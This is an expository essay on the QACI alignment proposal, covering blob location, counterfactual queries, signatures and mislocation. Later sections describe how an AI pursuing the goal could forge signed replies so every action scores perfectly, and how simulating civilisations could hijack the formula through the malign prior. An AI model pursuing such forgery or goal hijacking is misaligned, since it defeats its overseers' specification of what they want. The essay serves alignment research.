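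The quantum machine solves only part of the problem. Suppose a universe splits in two 1,000 times, which makes 2^1,000 branches. A classical machine that computes each branch separately needs about 2^1,000 steps to get through the thousandth split, so the quadratic weight of that moment is about 10^(−602). A quantum machine computes all the branches together and so avoids this delay, but each branch is still only 2^(−1,000), or about 10^(−301), of the whole, which by Leake's own standard means that it hardly exists.

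Leake takes up this difficulty in the forum note *Is quantum phenomena anthropic evidence for BQP=BPP?* The note begins with a person in a simulation. The computer running it pauses to calculate the billionth digit of pi, then resumes as before if the digit is even, or a trillion times slower if it is odd. If later steps of the computation count for less, the person's continued existence is some evidence that the digit is even. By the same reasoning, existing in a universe that splits constantly would be very surprising if a classical computer had to work through all the branches. Friends answered that after *N* splits there are 2^*N* copies of a person, each with a share of 2^(−*N*), so the shares still add up to one. Leake replied that those copies still come 2^*N* units of computing time later.

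That reply assumes that the underlying computer is classical, while the QACI model has a quantum one. But in the note, Leake finds it hard to imagine what it would mean to exist in one of exponentially many faint branches, and much easier to make sense of classical computation with a quadratic discount. If our own weight really is that small, a Game of Life that generates every possible brain state by brute force might contain copies of us with as much weight. Leake does not settle on an answer. For QACI, a tiny absolute weight is harmless in itself, since the scores depend on ratios. The danger is that universes that produce the same files in another way may not be equally faint.

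The choice of machine matters too, as it does for the simplicity prior K. Leake and Persson call for "some" universal machine and give no rule for choosing it. If a program that translates between two machines takes 500 cells, the choice can change the weight of a universe by a factor of 4^500, or about 10^301. That factor is much too small to make up for the billions of bits needed to supply Cindy's gigabyte to a universe that lacks it. But it could easily determine which of two universes that both contain the files gets more weight.

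### What counts as a later world-state

The sketch defines the future of a world-state with two runs of the machine. Let *s*(*n*, ω) be the share of ω after *n* steps from α, and D(*n*) the quadratic discount, proportional to 1/(*n* + 1)². Then

Future(ω1, ω2) = *c* · Σ D(*n*1) · D(*n*2) · *s*(*n*1, ω1) · *s*(*n*1 + *n*2, ω2), summed over all *n*1 and *n*2

The constant *c* makes the masses for α add up to 1. The formula searches for a path from α to ω1 and then for a longer path from α to ω2.

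The longer path does not have to pass through ω1. This makes no difference in a universe with a single history, where everything later than ω1 also follows from it, but it matters in a universe that branches. Suppose a quantum coin lands heads in one branch and tails in the other, with equal shares. Under this formula, a heads world ten steps later belongs to the future of the tails world just as much as a tails world does. Likewise, the world-states that the formula counts as coming after Cindy reads a question include those in which she has only seen noise.

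SimilarPasts has the same fault. Two equally heavy world-states at the same step get the same score whether their branches separated a moment ago or near the beginning of the universe, so the score does not measure shared history. Starting the second run from ω1 instead of α would seem to make both functions do what the location formula needs. The general definition allows this, and the formula itself could stay the same.

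Leake presented this part as unfinished. The dialogue ends with a list of open tasks, where Leake admits to lacking "super strong confidence" in how the physics is put together and asks for help from someone who understands physics much better. Leake also mentions having no mathematical education and doing no serious mathematics before QACI.

### Physics with real numbers

Physicists normally describe positions and fields with real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, and no Turing machine can store such a number in full. Leake proposes computing the universe repeatedly with increasing precision. The program computes one step with every number cut to one binary digit, then two steps with two digits, then three steps with three. It eventually computes any moment a finite time after the beginning so precisely that nobody inside could tell the universe from one computed exactly.

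Small errors can grow quickly in such a computation, but later runs carry enough digits to compensate. Suppose that errors double at every step and that we want 100 correct binary digits at step 1,000. Each doubling loses one digit, so the computation needs about 1,100 digits, which run number 1,100 has. By then the program has computed about 600,000 steps in total, a modest number under the quadratic discount.

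A character objects that this would be only an approximation of us. Leake's stand-in replies that we might be the approximation and could not tell. This reply holds as long as the machine can produce the digits. A short program can print any number of digits of pi, but if the universe began from numbers with random digits, the starting tape would have to contain them. Each cell reduces the weight by a factor of about four, so 1,100 random digits for one number reduce it by a factor of about 10^662. QACI may not need an exact copy of our universe, only one with the right files and a person who would answer as Cindy would.

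Physics could also be uncomputable in a stronger sense. Another character suggests giving the universal program a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that correctly tells whether any program will ever stop. Leake's stand-in says the model could allow for this by giving a share of 1/(*n*²*m*²) to the *m*-th sub-step of an oracle call at step *n*, but sees no reason to, because ordinary computation already explains what we observe. Asked what would happen if the whole view were wrong, the stand-in can only say that it depends on how it is wrong.

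The formula has no term for "none of these universes", so if ours is missing from the sum, the remaining universes still determine the AI's goal, however badly they fit. This concern is separate from the objection that no AI could compute the formula. *The formal goal is a pointer* answers that objection by arguing that an AI's makers need only point strongly to their values, but the pointing fails if those values lie outside everything the formula ranges over.

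### The two observation blobs

The general scoring formula had a factor for how much a universe looks like ours. QACI supplies it with the two observation blobs, μ1 and μ2. Leake and Persson would probably include:

- a full explanation of QACI with its mathematics
- the AI's code
- a copy of Wikipedia and other large parts of the internet
- a copy of a large language model

The makers produce μ1 before the question blob, and μ2 after it but before they launch the AI. μ2 would mostly be μ1 with more and newer content. The AI chooses a single action based on a fixed set of observations, whereas an ordinary agent would keep collecting observations as it acted.

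The blobs give the AI information about what sort of world it is in and how it is being run, and they reduce the weight of universes that do not contain them. Suppose a very simple universe has a prior weight of 2^(−100), but extracting our Wikipedia from it takes a program of a billion bits. A universe with a prior weight of 2^(−5,000) that actually contains Wikipedia, where a program of 10,000 bits can find it, then ends up with far more weight.

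This works only if finding the blobs requires a world that contains them. Leake therefore does not let the shared location information ξ reuse the observations without adding to its complexity, since programs could then return them as constants. A mask made from Wikipedia would add almost no complexity, and a decoder could use it to read Wikipedia out of any long stretch of empty cells, so every universe with enough empty space would count as containing our Wikipedia.

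Leake and Persson also consider replacing the fixed files with a table whose entries a program fetches from the internet when the AI looks them up. The table would appear constant to the AI and could draw on far more of the world than anyone could download in advance. They conclude that the security risks probably rule this out. Fetching entries after the launch would also weaken the protection against tampering, because a web page's contents may by then depend on what the AI has done.

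The search for the blobs follows the order of events. The formula first looks for μ1 anywhere in the universe of α. It then looks for both the question and μ2 in the future of the world-state that contains μ1, and keeps only the combinations that meet a further condition:

Future(ω_q, ω_μ2) > Future(ω_μ2, ω_q)

Here ω_q is the world-state containing the question, and ω_μ2 is the world-state containing the second observation. Suppose a universe has a single history, in which the question first exists at step 100 and μ2 at step 150. The left side is positive, because a run can reach the question and a longer one can reach μ2. The right side is zero, because no run of 150 steps or more ends at step 100. Leake's stand-in calls this way of placing the question between the two observations "a bit hacky". With the sketched version of Future, it compares only the times at which things happen, so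 it could also accept a second observation from a different branch.

The makers finish μ2 before they launch the AI, so the condition is meant to ensure that the question also comes before the launch. It does not require the answer to come before μ2. Leake and Persson considered tying the search more closely to the AI by also locating its running code or the action it returns, but were not sure this would help.

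## Replacing the question and finding the answer

Once the search has located the question blob, QACI can define what Cindy would have written in reply to any other text of the same length. The definition replaces the blob with the new text, runs the altered world forward, and looks for a reply in its future. Leake and Persson call this a query.

In Leake's story, Cindy also replies to the noise, and her real reply marks the place where the imagined one would appear. The later mathematics doesn't use a real reply. Instead, the search identifies the imagined reply by its signature, a string of extra bits attached to it. In Leake's dialogue, the user reads the new file and writes something only if the file looks like a question, so the real Cindy may write nothing.

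### One query from start to end

A query takes the initial state α of a universe, the insertion function γ_q for the question blob, the shared location information ξ and a counterfactual question *q′*. It gives a weight to every possible reply π:

QACI(α, γ_q, ξ, *q′*)(π) = Σ Loc(α, Future(γ_q(*q′*), ·), Sign(π, *q′*), ξ)(γ_r), summed over all insertion functions γ_r

The dot stands for any later world-state, so Future(γ_q(*q′*), ·) is the weighting over world-states that the location formula uses. Sign(π, *q′*) is the reply together with its signature.

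Suppose that *q′* is "what is 17 times 23?", which has 20 characters, followed by 999,999,980 spaces.

1. The search finds Cindy's noise in the universe of α, which gives γ_q.
2. Applied to the padded question, γ_q returns a world-state in which the file opens with a sentence.
3. That world runs forward. Cindy reads the file, multiplies and types 391. Her computer pads the reply to the required length, computes the signature and stores the two together.
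4. The location formula searches the future of the altered world for "391" with the matching signature. The total weight it finds is the weight of this reply.
5. The same search covers every other reply, including 381 and all possible gibberish.

The signature takes up 2^31 bits, or about 268 megabytes. A signed reply must be as long as the question blob, which leaves Cindy about 732 megabytes for her text. Leake gives her about a week in the dialogue, compared with a day in the first version.

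The weights might be 2^(−10,000) for 391, 2^(−10,007) for 381 and 2^(−10,009) for a complaint that the file is broken. Rescaled to add up to 1, they are about 99.0, 0.8 and 0.2 percent. Leake keeps the whole distribution, not just the top reply, so that whatever reads the result can skip a reply that isn't valid mathematics and try the next.

These percentages are not the chances that Cindy gives each reply, because for each decoder the location formula keeps only the matching world-state with the most mass. Suppose the altered world leads to 100 later world-states, each with a slightly different share close to 1 percent. Cindy has written 391 in 99 of them and 381 in one. The formula counts only the heaviest of the 99 for 391 and the single world-state for 381, so the two replies get nearly the same weight. Adding up the mass of all the matching world-states would give the right proportions,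 but it would remove the safeguard against later forgeries.

Running the altered world forward also requires a better version of Future than the one Leake and Persson sketch. Their version multiplies every weight by the altered world's share of the real universe. If the altered world never occurs there, every reply gets a weight of zero. If it occurs in a branch with a very small share, the search still covers later world-states in all the ordinary branches, and a signed reply to this question from anyone there would outweigh the imagined Cindy's. Starting the second run from the altered world would solve both problems.

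### Signatures

Leake added the cryptography because without it the search would return whatever is easiest to find. Suppose Cindy saves her reply on a one-terabyte drive, half of which is a single blank stretch. A decoder can start reading at any of about 8 trillion positions. About 4 trillion of them give a gigabyte of zeros, and one gives her reply. If all the addresses are about equally simple, the blank file gets about 4 trillion times as much weight as the reply.

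The signature comes from a hash function, which turns a string of any length into a string of fixed length that looks random and changes completely if the input changes at all:

Sign(π, *q′*) = Hash(π ‖ *q′*) ‖ π

The symbol ‖ joins two strings. A blank file now fails, because the hash of a blank reply and the question is not a row of zeros. Including *q′* prevents a reply to one question from counting as a reply to another. The counterfactual questions need no signature, since the formula inserts them and doesn't have to find them.

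Leake and Persson state three demands on the hash function:

- The AI must be unable to compute it, even with very clever tricks, while people outside the AI can afford to. They suggest a function that requires a quantum computer, with the AI restricted to classical ones.
- Computing it must take longer than correct versions of the decoder *f* and the encoder *g* could afford to run.
- It should rarely give two inputs the same output, since a signature could then pass from one reply or question to another.

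The first demand is meant to stop the AI from forging replies. It needn't stop the AI from estimating what Cindy would say, because the AI can assume that her computer signs correctly without working out the signature itself. But restricting one AI to classical hardware doesn't restrict other AIs or prevent this one from building a quantum computer later. Cindy would also need a quantum computer of her own before her time ran out.

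The second demand matters because a decoder could produce the signature itself, with a mask that makes a blank gigabyte read as a signed reply. A mask for the question blob needs as many bits as the blob, but a signed reply can be described in perhaps a few thousand bits, which cover the code of the hash function, the question and the text of the reply. The only protection against a mask that forges the reply is the amount of computation needed to produce the signature.

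The strength of this protection depends on the simplicity prior. The usual prior ignores computing time, so a decoder with the finished signature written into it would count as simple, however long the signature took to compute. Leake and Persson's version of the prior and their location formula both penalize computing time, but only mildly. A decoder has to process the entire world-state, which might take 10^50 steps, so a hash that takes 10^25 steps would make no noticeable difference. A hash that takes 10^120 steps would make a forging decoder about 10^70 times slower, which counts against it about as much as 230 extra bits of description. Making the signature longer doesn't help much, because a program can compute the signature instead of storing it.

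The hash must therefore be infeasible for classical programs to compute but feasible for Cindy, so making it slow is not enough. A quantum algorithm might achieve this if BQP is larger than BPP, but Leake and Persson do not name one. They chose the length of 2^31 bits because it felt sufficient, and they hope to find a formal way to check that neither the AI nor the location programs are computing the hash.

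The dialogue contains two other ideas. One is to include information closely tied to our world in the hash. The published formula uses only the reply and the question, and a question like the one about 17 and 23 contains nothing specific to our world. The other, from Leake's list of open problems, is to drop the compute-intensive hash and require *f* and *g* to be agents trying to locate the blob in the intended way. This would again require a definition of agents, which Leake had avoided needing by searching for bitstrings.

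### A replacement that scrambles everything else

Signatures help find the reply in the altered world, but whether the person who writes it is still Cindy depends on what else the encoder changes when it inserts the question. Those changes are the hardest part of the query to get right, because the round-trip test barely restricts them.

Suppose a world has eight cells, where the first four hold the blob 1011 and the last four hold 0110. A bad decoder reads the first four cells as the blob. It copies the last four into the remainder τ if the first cell is 1, and flips them before copying if the first cell is 0. The encoder reverses this, so it flips the last four cells whenever the new blob starts with 0.

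```
                           blob   rest
real world-state           1011   0110
ordinary encoder, 0000     0000   0110
bad encoder, 0000          0000   1001
```

The bad pair passes the test for all sixteen blobs. It also returns the real world-state when given the original 1011, so adding that as a requirement would not exclude the pair. In a realistic universe, the same trick would insert a legible question into a world where Cindy's room and brain had turned into noise.

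The similar-pasts factor is supposed to penalise such pairs. Suppose that a universe splits in two at every step, that we ignore the discount for later steps, and that Future starts its second run from the earlier world-state. After *N* splits, each branch has a share of 2^(−*N*). If two branches have a common ancestor after *d* splits, it adds this much to their score:

2^(−*d*) · 2^(−(*N*−*d*)) · 2^(−(*N*−*d*)) = 2^(*d*−2*N*)

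Each later common ancestor counts twice as much as the one before. Two branches that separated after 900 of 1,000 splits score about 2^100 times as high as two that separated after 800. A world with noise in place of Cindy, if it occurs at all, must have separated from ours very long ago, so it scores close to zero.

However, the formula averages over all possible replacements. The bad encoder in the example flips the other cells for eight of the sixteen blobs and leaves them unchanged for the rest, so it keeps about half of the ordinary encoder's score. Making an encoder's description one bit longer would lower its score by as much.

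The average is even less useful for the questions that people would actually ask. Almost all replacements for Cindy's gigabyte are random noise. Suppose an encoder scrambles the world only if the new blob ends in a million spaces. Only one replacement in 2^8,000,000 does, so the average hardly changes, yet the encoder scrambles the world for every short question. The extra rule makes the program longer, and if it takes 100 bits, the usual simplicity prior divides the pair's weight by 2^100. That may well be enough, but the simplicity prior provides this protection, not the comparison of pasts.

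Averaging only over texts that look like questions would test the right cases, though the designers would then have to define such texts.

### Finding the branch where the data came out differently

An encoder that changes nothing else in the world can also fail. *Why are counterfactuals elusive?* gives the example of replacing a block of clear air with a rain cloud. People would notice the cloud appearing from nowhere and react to that, which isn't what someone asking about rain had in mind. The essay argues that the changes we imagine usually don't specify a single physical change, and that sometimes no physical change matches them.

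As planned, Cindy expects a sentence to appear in place of noise. But the noise may exist in several places, such as the webcam's buffer, the stored file and the text editor's memory. If the encoder overwrites only the stored file after the editor has loaded it, Cindy still sees noise and writes no reply. If it overwrites the file earlier, she sees the question, but a copy of the noise in the buffer may make her suspect that someone has tampered with her computer.

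Leake's quantum reading, in which a replacement is a move to the branch where the random process produced the other text, would avoid this. In that branch, the light reached the webcam's sensor in a different pattern, so the buffer, the file and the screen all contain the other text without anyone pasting it in.

The similar-pasts factor favours this reading. An encoder that changes every copy of the noise produces worlds that share our history until the sensor recorded the light, whereas changing only one copy produces worlds that can occur only if a computer made billions of copying errors. This difference holds for nearly every replacement, including random ones, so it has a large effect on the average.

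Leake also noted that it matters a great deal whether the data to be replaced is random or more deterministic, like the AI's code. Different code would require different decisions by the AI's programmers, so the nearest branch with different code may have split from ours months or years earlier. Random data can come out differently without any change in those decisions.

Noise produces any particular gigabyte, including one that spells out a question, in only about 2^(−8,000,000,000) of the branches that agree with ours until the noise is generated. This factor is the same for every reply to a given question, so it doesn't affect how the replies compare. But it makes other explanations for a question in the file far more likely than noise. Suppose that in one branch in a trillion, a colleague secretly replaces the file with the question as a joke. A trillion is about 2^40, so these branches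 outweigh the one where noise produced the question by a factor of about 2^7,999,999,960. If QACI simply looked for the most common worlds in which the file contains the question, it would find worlds where a joke, a faulty program or sabotage put it there.

A reader made a similar point in the discussion of *splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention*. The reader imagined a world where quantum chance prevents an AI catastrophe because one researcher after another dies of an aneurysm just after working out how to build the AI. The reader doubted that this would be the smallest quantum change that could prevent the catastrophe, but still concluded that less likely worlds tend to be weirder.

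QACI avoids most of this by using an insertion function that keeps the remainder τ from the real world-state. This preserves the real Cindy and her real colleagues on that day and changes only the data. It works as long as τ includes everything that should stay the same and nothing that should change with the blob. A programmer could check this for one computer, but the formula relies on the weights of the location programs instead.

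The branch reading also changes what the imagined Cindy should believe. Under the plan, she should take a sentence in the file as a sign that her reply counts. But if all these branches exist, a Cindy who finds a sentence is far more likely to be the victim of a joke than to have seen random noise form one. She may also think that an AI is considering her as a hypothetical case, and nobody knows how much weight to give that possibility. She still has a good reason to answer carefully, because she would lose a few days if somebody is joking but may decide the AI's goal if nobody is. Her instructions should probably be to answer in either case, so that she doesn't spend those days looking for the culprit.

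### Demski's objection

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher known for his work on embedded agency, was the critic who worried under the story of Cindy that counterfactuals are under-defined. Leake replied that a formula can define the wrong counterfactual but cannot leave it undefined, and acknowledged that this formula might locate the blob in the wrong place or insert the question in an unintended way. Leake distinguished this from the risk that the formula is right but the AI makes poor guesses about it at first, and hoped there might be ways to check the guesses before letting the AI act.

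Demski answered that he was worried about the mathematics itself. He had found Leake's other posts on counterfactuals speculative, and he thought they seemed to rely on machinery that neither he nor Leake believed anyone had. Leake agreed that much remained to be worked out but pointed to progress on locating blobs. The exchange took place in February 2023 or later, and the fuller formulas followed in June. They define a result for every query, as Leake had promised, but the encoder that scrambles the world has a definite result too, so Demski's worry also applies to the June version.

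He also proposed that an AI should choose its way of reasoning about counterfactuals according to its best estimate of how humans would want it to reason. He thought the same about its values and about its prior, which should be an estimate of the prior that humans would endorse. For QACI, this would mean tracking uncertainty over kinds of counterfactual instead of assuming that one kind is correct. He added that managing this uncertainty raises its own complex questions.

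Suppose an AI considers three ways to insert a question: overwriting one copy of the noise, overwriting all copies, or moving to another quantum branch. If the question is "what is 17 times 23?", the choice makes little difference as long as Cindy sees the question, because she will probably write 391 each time. But her reply to "what should the utility function be?" could depend on whether she suspects a break-in. An AI that followed Demski's proposal would notice when the three methods give different answers and could look for actions that do well under all of them.

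QACI's location formula already spreads its weight over many insertion functions, so it doesn't depend on a single way of changing the world. But the weights depend on simplicity, running time and similarity of pasts, not on what people would think of the results. Demski wanted human judgement to influence them.

Leake doubted that this was necessary, replying that accuracy should be enough if the counterfactuals are implemented correctly, and that building human intentions into that part of the reasoning seemed difficult and "wonky". Leake thought ordinary utility maximisation should work. Another reader said that this relies on a utility function so demanding that an AI could not maximise it without developing the traits Demski had described.

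Leake's answer is convincing for the AI's estimates. If the formula is right, an AI that estimates it accurately needs no further opinion about counterfactuals. But accurate estimates can't help the designers choose the formula, because no observation will show what Cindy would have written. The designers have to rely on judgement, and Demski's proposal is a way to let the AI improve on that judgement later.

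QACI has its own circularity, because it learns what humans would endorse by querying Cindy, and the designers need a counterfactual to ask her even which kind of counterfactual to use. They could start with a rough one and let Cindy use her first reply to choose a better one for later queries. Her choice would be worth following only if the rough counterfactual had already produced a reply from someone who thinks like Cindy.

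## What happens when the data is not unique

A query reaches Cindy only if the search finds the copy of the question blob that she reads. Her file can fail to be unique in three ways. Another random process may produce the same bits by chance. Her own computer may hold an ordinary copy, such as a backup, a screenshot or a cached file. Or an agent may forge the file and surround it with a scene whose replies serve that agent's aims. A longer file helps only against accidental matches, because software can copy a large file as exactly as a small one.

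### Matches by accident

If a string of *n* random bits could turn up in *M* places, the expected number of accidental matches is *M*/2^*n*. In a random Game of Life grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, this number falls quickly as the string gets longer:

| Length of string | Horizontal runs of that length | Expected matches |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 997,000 | about 62,000 |
| 16 bits | 985,000 | about 15 |
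| 32 bits | 969,000 | about 0.0002 |
| 64 bits | 937,000 | about 5 in 100 trillion |

The expected number of matches drops below one at about 20 bits, because 2^20 is about a million and the grid has about a million places. For a much larger world with 10^120 places, the same calculation gives about 3 × 10^(−31) expected matches for a 500-bit string, and Cindy's file is 16 million times as long.

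This calculation assumes that each random process has a single outcome. In a universe that branches over every quantum event, 64 tosses of a quantum coin produce 2^64 branches, and each 64-bit string occurs in one of them. Every device that records enough quantum noise therefore holds Cindy's file in some branch. That branch has a share of only 2^(−*n*), but if Cindy's noise was also quantum noise, the branch in which her computer recorded the file has the same share.

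Suppose a million other devices on Earth record a gigabyte of noise on the same day. Without branching, Cindy's computer is almost certainly the only one with her file. With branching, it is one of about a million places with equal shares, and a longer file would reduce every share by the same factor.

The makers might reduce this problem by copying the question blob into μ2, the observation blob they produce later. The formula requires μ2 to come after the question. If a stranger's device recorded Cindy's noise, it did so in a different branch from the one where her makers wrote μ2, so a version of Future that respects branches would reject that recording. The version that Leake and Persson sketch compares only times, so it would accept the recording.

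### Ordinary copies

Cindy's file may be on her disk, in the memory of her text editor, on her screen and on a backup drive. Each copy matches perfectly, and each has its own decoder. If the addresses are about equally simple, a decoder for the backup gets about as much weight as one for the copy she reads.

If the encoder inserts a question only into the backup, Cindy still sees noise and writes nothing. The search then finds no real signed reply, but it doesn't return zero, because some decoder with a mask can always read a signed reply out of unrelated data. These false replies have extremely little weight.

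That would make them harmless if the formula left their weight unchanged, but in the final step, *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* rescales the results from each question location to total 1, unless there are none. Leake wanted this so that a hypothesis would not lose weight if a long deliberation produced answers that are hard to find. But it also means that if the two question locations have equal weight, nonsense from the backup drive counts as much as Cindy's considered reply.

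The makers can limit ordinary copies by switching off backups and generating the noise on a computer that stores it in as few places as possible. The comparison of pasts also helps, because it favours encoders that change every copy together.

### Why noise might cancel

Leake uses the term "mislocation" for a blob location that picks out the wrong thing, and divides mislocations by cause. A naive mislocation is an accident, such as picking out the backup drive or a chance match. An adversarial mislocation is one that some agent arranged to influence the AI.

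Leake hopes that naive mislocations are "not a huge deal" because QACI averages the action-scoring functions from all locations. The functions from correct locations should agree with each other, while the others should vary without a consistent pattern. Leake calls some of the mislocations "boltzmann blobs", after Boltzmann brains, hypothetical brains that form when random particles happen to fall into the right arrangement.

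Suppose the correct locations have only 1 percent of the weight, and they score action A at 0.9 and action B at 0.1. The other 99 percent belongs to a million wrong locations, each of which gives both actions random scores between 0 and 1. The correct locations put A ahead by 0.008. The random scores nearly cancel and typically shift the difference by about 0.0004, so A wins easily.

Now suppose that an adversary controls 2 percent of the weight and scores A at 0 and B at 1. The adversary's locations give B a lead of 0.02, more than twice the lead that the correct locations give A. They don't cancel each other because the adversary chose them all to favor B. A small share of the weight is therefore enough, as long as it is larger than the share of the correct locations.

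Noise also does more harm when the AI has many actions to choose from. If an action is a file of a million bits, there are 2^1,000,000 possible actions. A few of them will, by luck, get high scores from most of the million random functions, and the luckiest will average about 0.8 instead of 0.5. The correct locations can change an action's score by at most 0.01, so an AI that searched all the actions would choose one of the lucky ones.

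Real noise probably looks different. Short replies are the easiest for a mask to supply, and the shortest valid piece of mathematics may be a function that gives every action the same score, which would not affect the choice of action. A slightly longer function might reward actions that begin with many zeros, and all the wrong locations that return it would favour those same actions, even without an adversary. Leake's hope is reasonable if most false replies are constant or varied, but nobody has worked out what they would be.

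### Forgeries by an AI on Earth

The nearest possible forger is the AI pursuing the QACI goal, since its task would be easier if the scoring function gave every action a perfect score. Leake therefore wants the formula to work even if this AI fills almost everything it can reach with fake intervals that are as easy as possible to find.

The AI's goal is a deterministic expression that takes no input, and Leake's stand-in in the dialogue concludes that the AI cannot hijack the true result. But the expression describes whole universes, including the part of the future that the AI shapes. If the AI would produce fake intervals, the correct value of the expression already includes them. Whether the AI would treat this as a reason to produce them depends on its decision theory, the rule that connects its choices with their consequences.

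Forgers can also appear in the imagined world. After Cindy replies, she or somebody else may launch an AI there, which could find the question in her old files and write its own signed replies. When a character in the dialogue raises this, Leake responds with the nearest-in-time rule. For each decoder, the formula keeps only the matching world-state with the most mass, which should usually be the earliest.

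The rule does less than this purpose requires, because it compares only world-states in which the same decoder finds the same data. The formula searches separately for each candidate reply, so it never compares Cindy's reply with a different one that an AI writes a thousand years later. It finds the earliest moment at which the forged reply exists and keeps it. The rule does stop a forger from gaining anything by leaving a file at one address for a billion years, because the decoder for that address counts the file only once.

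A late forgery also loses weight because later steps are discounted quadratically. If Cindy replies after a week, a forgery after 1,000 years comes about 52,000 times as late, which reduces its weight as much as 31 extra bits of description would. After a billion years, the reduction is equivalent to about 71 bits. An AI with so much time could easily more than offset this by writing its reply somewhere very simple to describe. If that location takes 100 fewer bits to describe than Cindy's, the forgery outweighs her reply by a factor of about 500 million, even after a billion years.

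Keeping only the earliest match across all decoders would not solve this. A decoder with a mask can read any file out of the first world-state that is large enough, so its match would always come before the one on Cindy's computer. The simplicity weight is needed to exclude masks, but it also lets a later agent compete by being easy to find.

Branching could make the rule much stronger. Suppose our universe splits in two only once per second. After 1,000 years it has split about 32 billion times, and a typical world-state has a share of about 2^(−32,000,000,000). For each decoder, the formula keeps only the heaviest match, so a forger would have to make up for billions of bits, which no simple address can do. This fails if the shares are exactly equal, because the matching world-states then tie, the formula counts them all, and their shares add up again.

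A different defence is to require that the interval come before the AI. Leake originally wanted to locate the question, the answer and the AI, and to accept only combinations in which they occur in that order. The formula could then identify the point where the AI first appears in most of the mass, and ignore all later intervals. Leake thought that this favoured treating each universe as a separate program, since the meaning of "first" is less clear when one program runs all universes together.

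The June formula instead requires the question to come before the second observation blob. A forger can satisfy this by copying the whole sequence. The AI receives both observation blobs as input, and its goal has to contain the question blob because the formula searches for it. After the launch, the AI could therefore write a new copy of μ1, then a fake question, then a copy of μ2, all in the correct order. Leake and Persson considered locating the AI's code as well, but a forger could copy that too.

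Even a perfect version of this requirement would cover only one AI. Other AIs may exist before Cindy generates her noise, and a later AI could write a false answer to a question that really did come first.

Keeping the data private gives better protection against some of these forgers. If the makers never publish the question blob, an unrelated AI cannot copy it without stealing it or the goal that contains it. But the AI that pursues the goal has to know the blob, and it could pass the blob on to other systems.

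The signature involves no secret, so anyone who can compute the hash can sign any reply. Under the story of Cindy, before the June formula added signatures, Leake had suggested tying the answer to a unique, randomly generated key. With a public-key scheme, the formula would contain a public key for checking signatures, and only Cindy would have the private key for making them. If she destroyed the private key after signing, an AI that appeared a century later would have to break the scheme or recover the key from some physical trace. But an AI already on Cindy's computer could take the key before she destroyed it.

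### Civilisations that simulate the scene

The forgers that are hardest to exclude may live beyond Earth, or even in another universe. QACI sums over every universe its model can describe, and some may contain civilisations that want to decide what a powerful AI does here. They could simulate Earth up to Cindy's reply, change the reply, and store the result where a simple decoder would find it.

Mark Xu (2020) examines an attack of this kind in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, which develops an argument by Christiano. The Solomonoff prior assigns a probability to a string by adding up the weights of all programs that output it, giving longer programs less weight. Suppose we use it to predict what a person will type next. One program simulates the person's surroundings, another simulates the universe and then picks out this person's typing, and a third simulates a different universe whose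 inhabitants simulate ours. The third can be the shortest if the other universe has simple laws and its inhabitants put their predictions somewhere easy to describe.

The inhabitants could predict correctly until an important decision depends on the next symbol, and then output whatever serves their aims. Xu argues that this doesn't make the program longer, because the program doesn't have to specify when to cheat. It specifies only the laws and initial state of a universe, and the agents who evolve there come up with the plan to cheat.

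Xu estimates that 10 to 1,000 bytes may be enough to describe a universe with such agents and a place to read their output. The Game of Life needs perhaps 4 bytes in a suitable language, an initial pattern that leads to intelligent life perhaps 8, and a rule for reading a cell perhaps 2. These are guesses, and the figure for the initial pattern is especially speculative. Xu estimates that identifying one important decision in our world takes about a million bytes, so describing the other universe adds little by comparison.

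QACI differs from a Solomonoff predictor in ways that might seem to protect it. Kosoy's review of Xu's essay attributes the vulnerability to three features: a preference for simple explanations, enough intelligence to reason about which civilisations exist in other universes, and hypotheses that refer directly to the AI's own observations. Such hypotheses need a "bridge rule", which specifies where in a universe the AI's observations occur. In a realistic universe, the rule may have to be long to pick out one computer among many objects. Simulators can put the AI's observations in a prominent place, which makes the rule shorter and the simulation more probable.

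QACI describes universes from the outside, so it doesn't use hypotheses about a stream of inputs. But its decoders serve the same purpose as bridge rules, because each specifies where and how to read a file from a world-state, and the formula gives more weight to shorter decoders. Simulators could gain weight in QACI in the way Kosoy describes.

None of the defences against forgers on Earth is of much use here:

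- The nearest-in-time rule works within one universe and doesn't compare our Earth with a simulation of it elsewhere.
- The order of events is correct in the simulation, since the simulated Cindy receives her question before anyone launches the AI.
- Private data remains private among simulated people, but the simulators can read all of it.
- The simulated computer signs the reply, or the simulators compute the signature themselves on whatever hardware their physics allows.

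The remaining protection is that QACI gives later steps less weight, and the simulators need time to evolve, learn the laws of their universe and simulate ours. Xu discusses a similar measure, the speed prior, which penalises a program by the logarithm of its running time. It might help, but a universe whose agents work quickly could still have the most influence. QACI's quadratic discount is also mild. If a simulation finishes 10^200 times as late as the real event, the penalty is about 1,330 bits. If the simulators made all the files 5,000 bits easier to locate, the simulation would still have far more weight than the real event.

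Branching makes matters worse in this case. If our universe has split once per second since the Big Bang, a typical world-state today has a share of about 2^(−4 × 10^17). A machine in a universe without branching could write out every possible gigabyte. It would reach Cindy's file after about 2^8,000,000,000 rounds, and the quadratic discount would reduce the file's weight by a factor of about 2^16,000,000,000. That is much smaller than the factor by which branching reduces the real Cindy's weight. Writing out every possible terabyte to cover the observation blobs would not change the outcome. A civilisation could attach a simulated Cindy to each file without needing to know which file was real.

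The result depends on how the formula treats branches with tiny shares. In a universe that does branch, forgers have an easier method. They can measure quantum noise, use the output as the question blob and build a scene around it. One of their branches will contain Cindy's file, with about the same share that noise gives the real one. Leake asked for someone who understands physics better to work out whether hostile superintelligences could use many-worlds to forge "any blob or observation" this way.

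The observation blobs make forgery harder, but by less than their size suggests. Forgers could simulate many planets like Earth and let each history produce its own encyclopaedia. This would be less wasteful than tossing a quantum coin for every bit of Wikipedia, because the text follows many regularities. Wikipedia's exact text would be very rare among the simulations, as it is among the branches of the real Earth's history.

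Some objections that Xu considers also apply to QACI. Civilisations with different aims might cancel out each other's influence. Xu replies that one simple universe may have more weight than all the others, and that even 100 equally influential ones could in effect take turns if each made an attempt with a probability of 1 percent. Simulating another universe precisely might also take more resources than the benefit justifies. Whether it does depends on the stakes, and few decisions could matter more to outsiders than the permanent goal of a superintelligence. Xu mentions Christiano's suggestion that a desperate humanity might use the Solomonoff prior to construct a utility function for the entire future, and expects the result to represent the values of some simulated universe.

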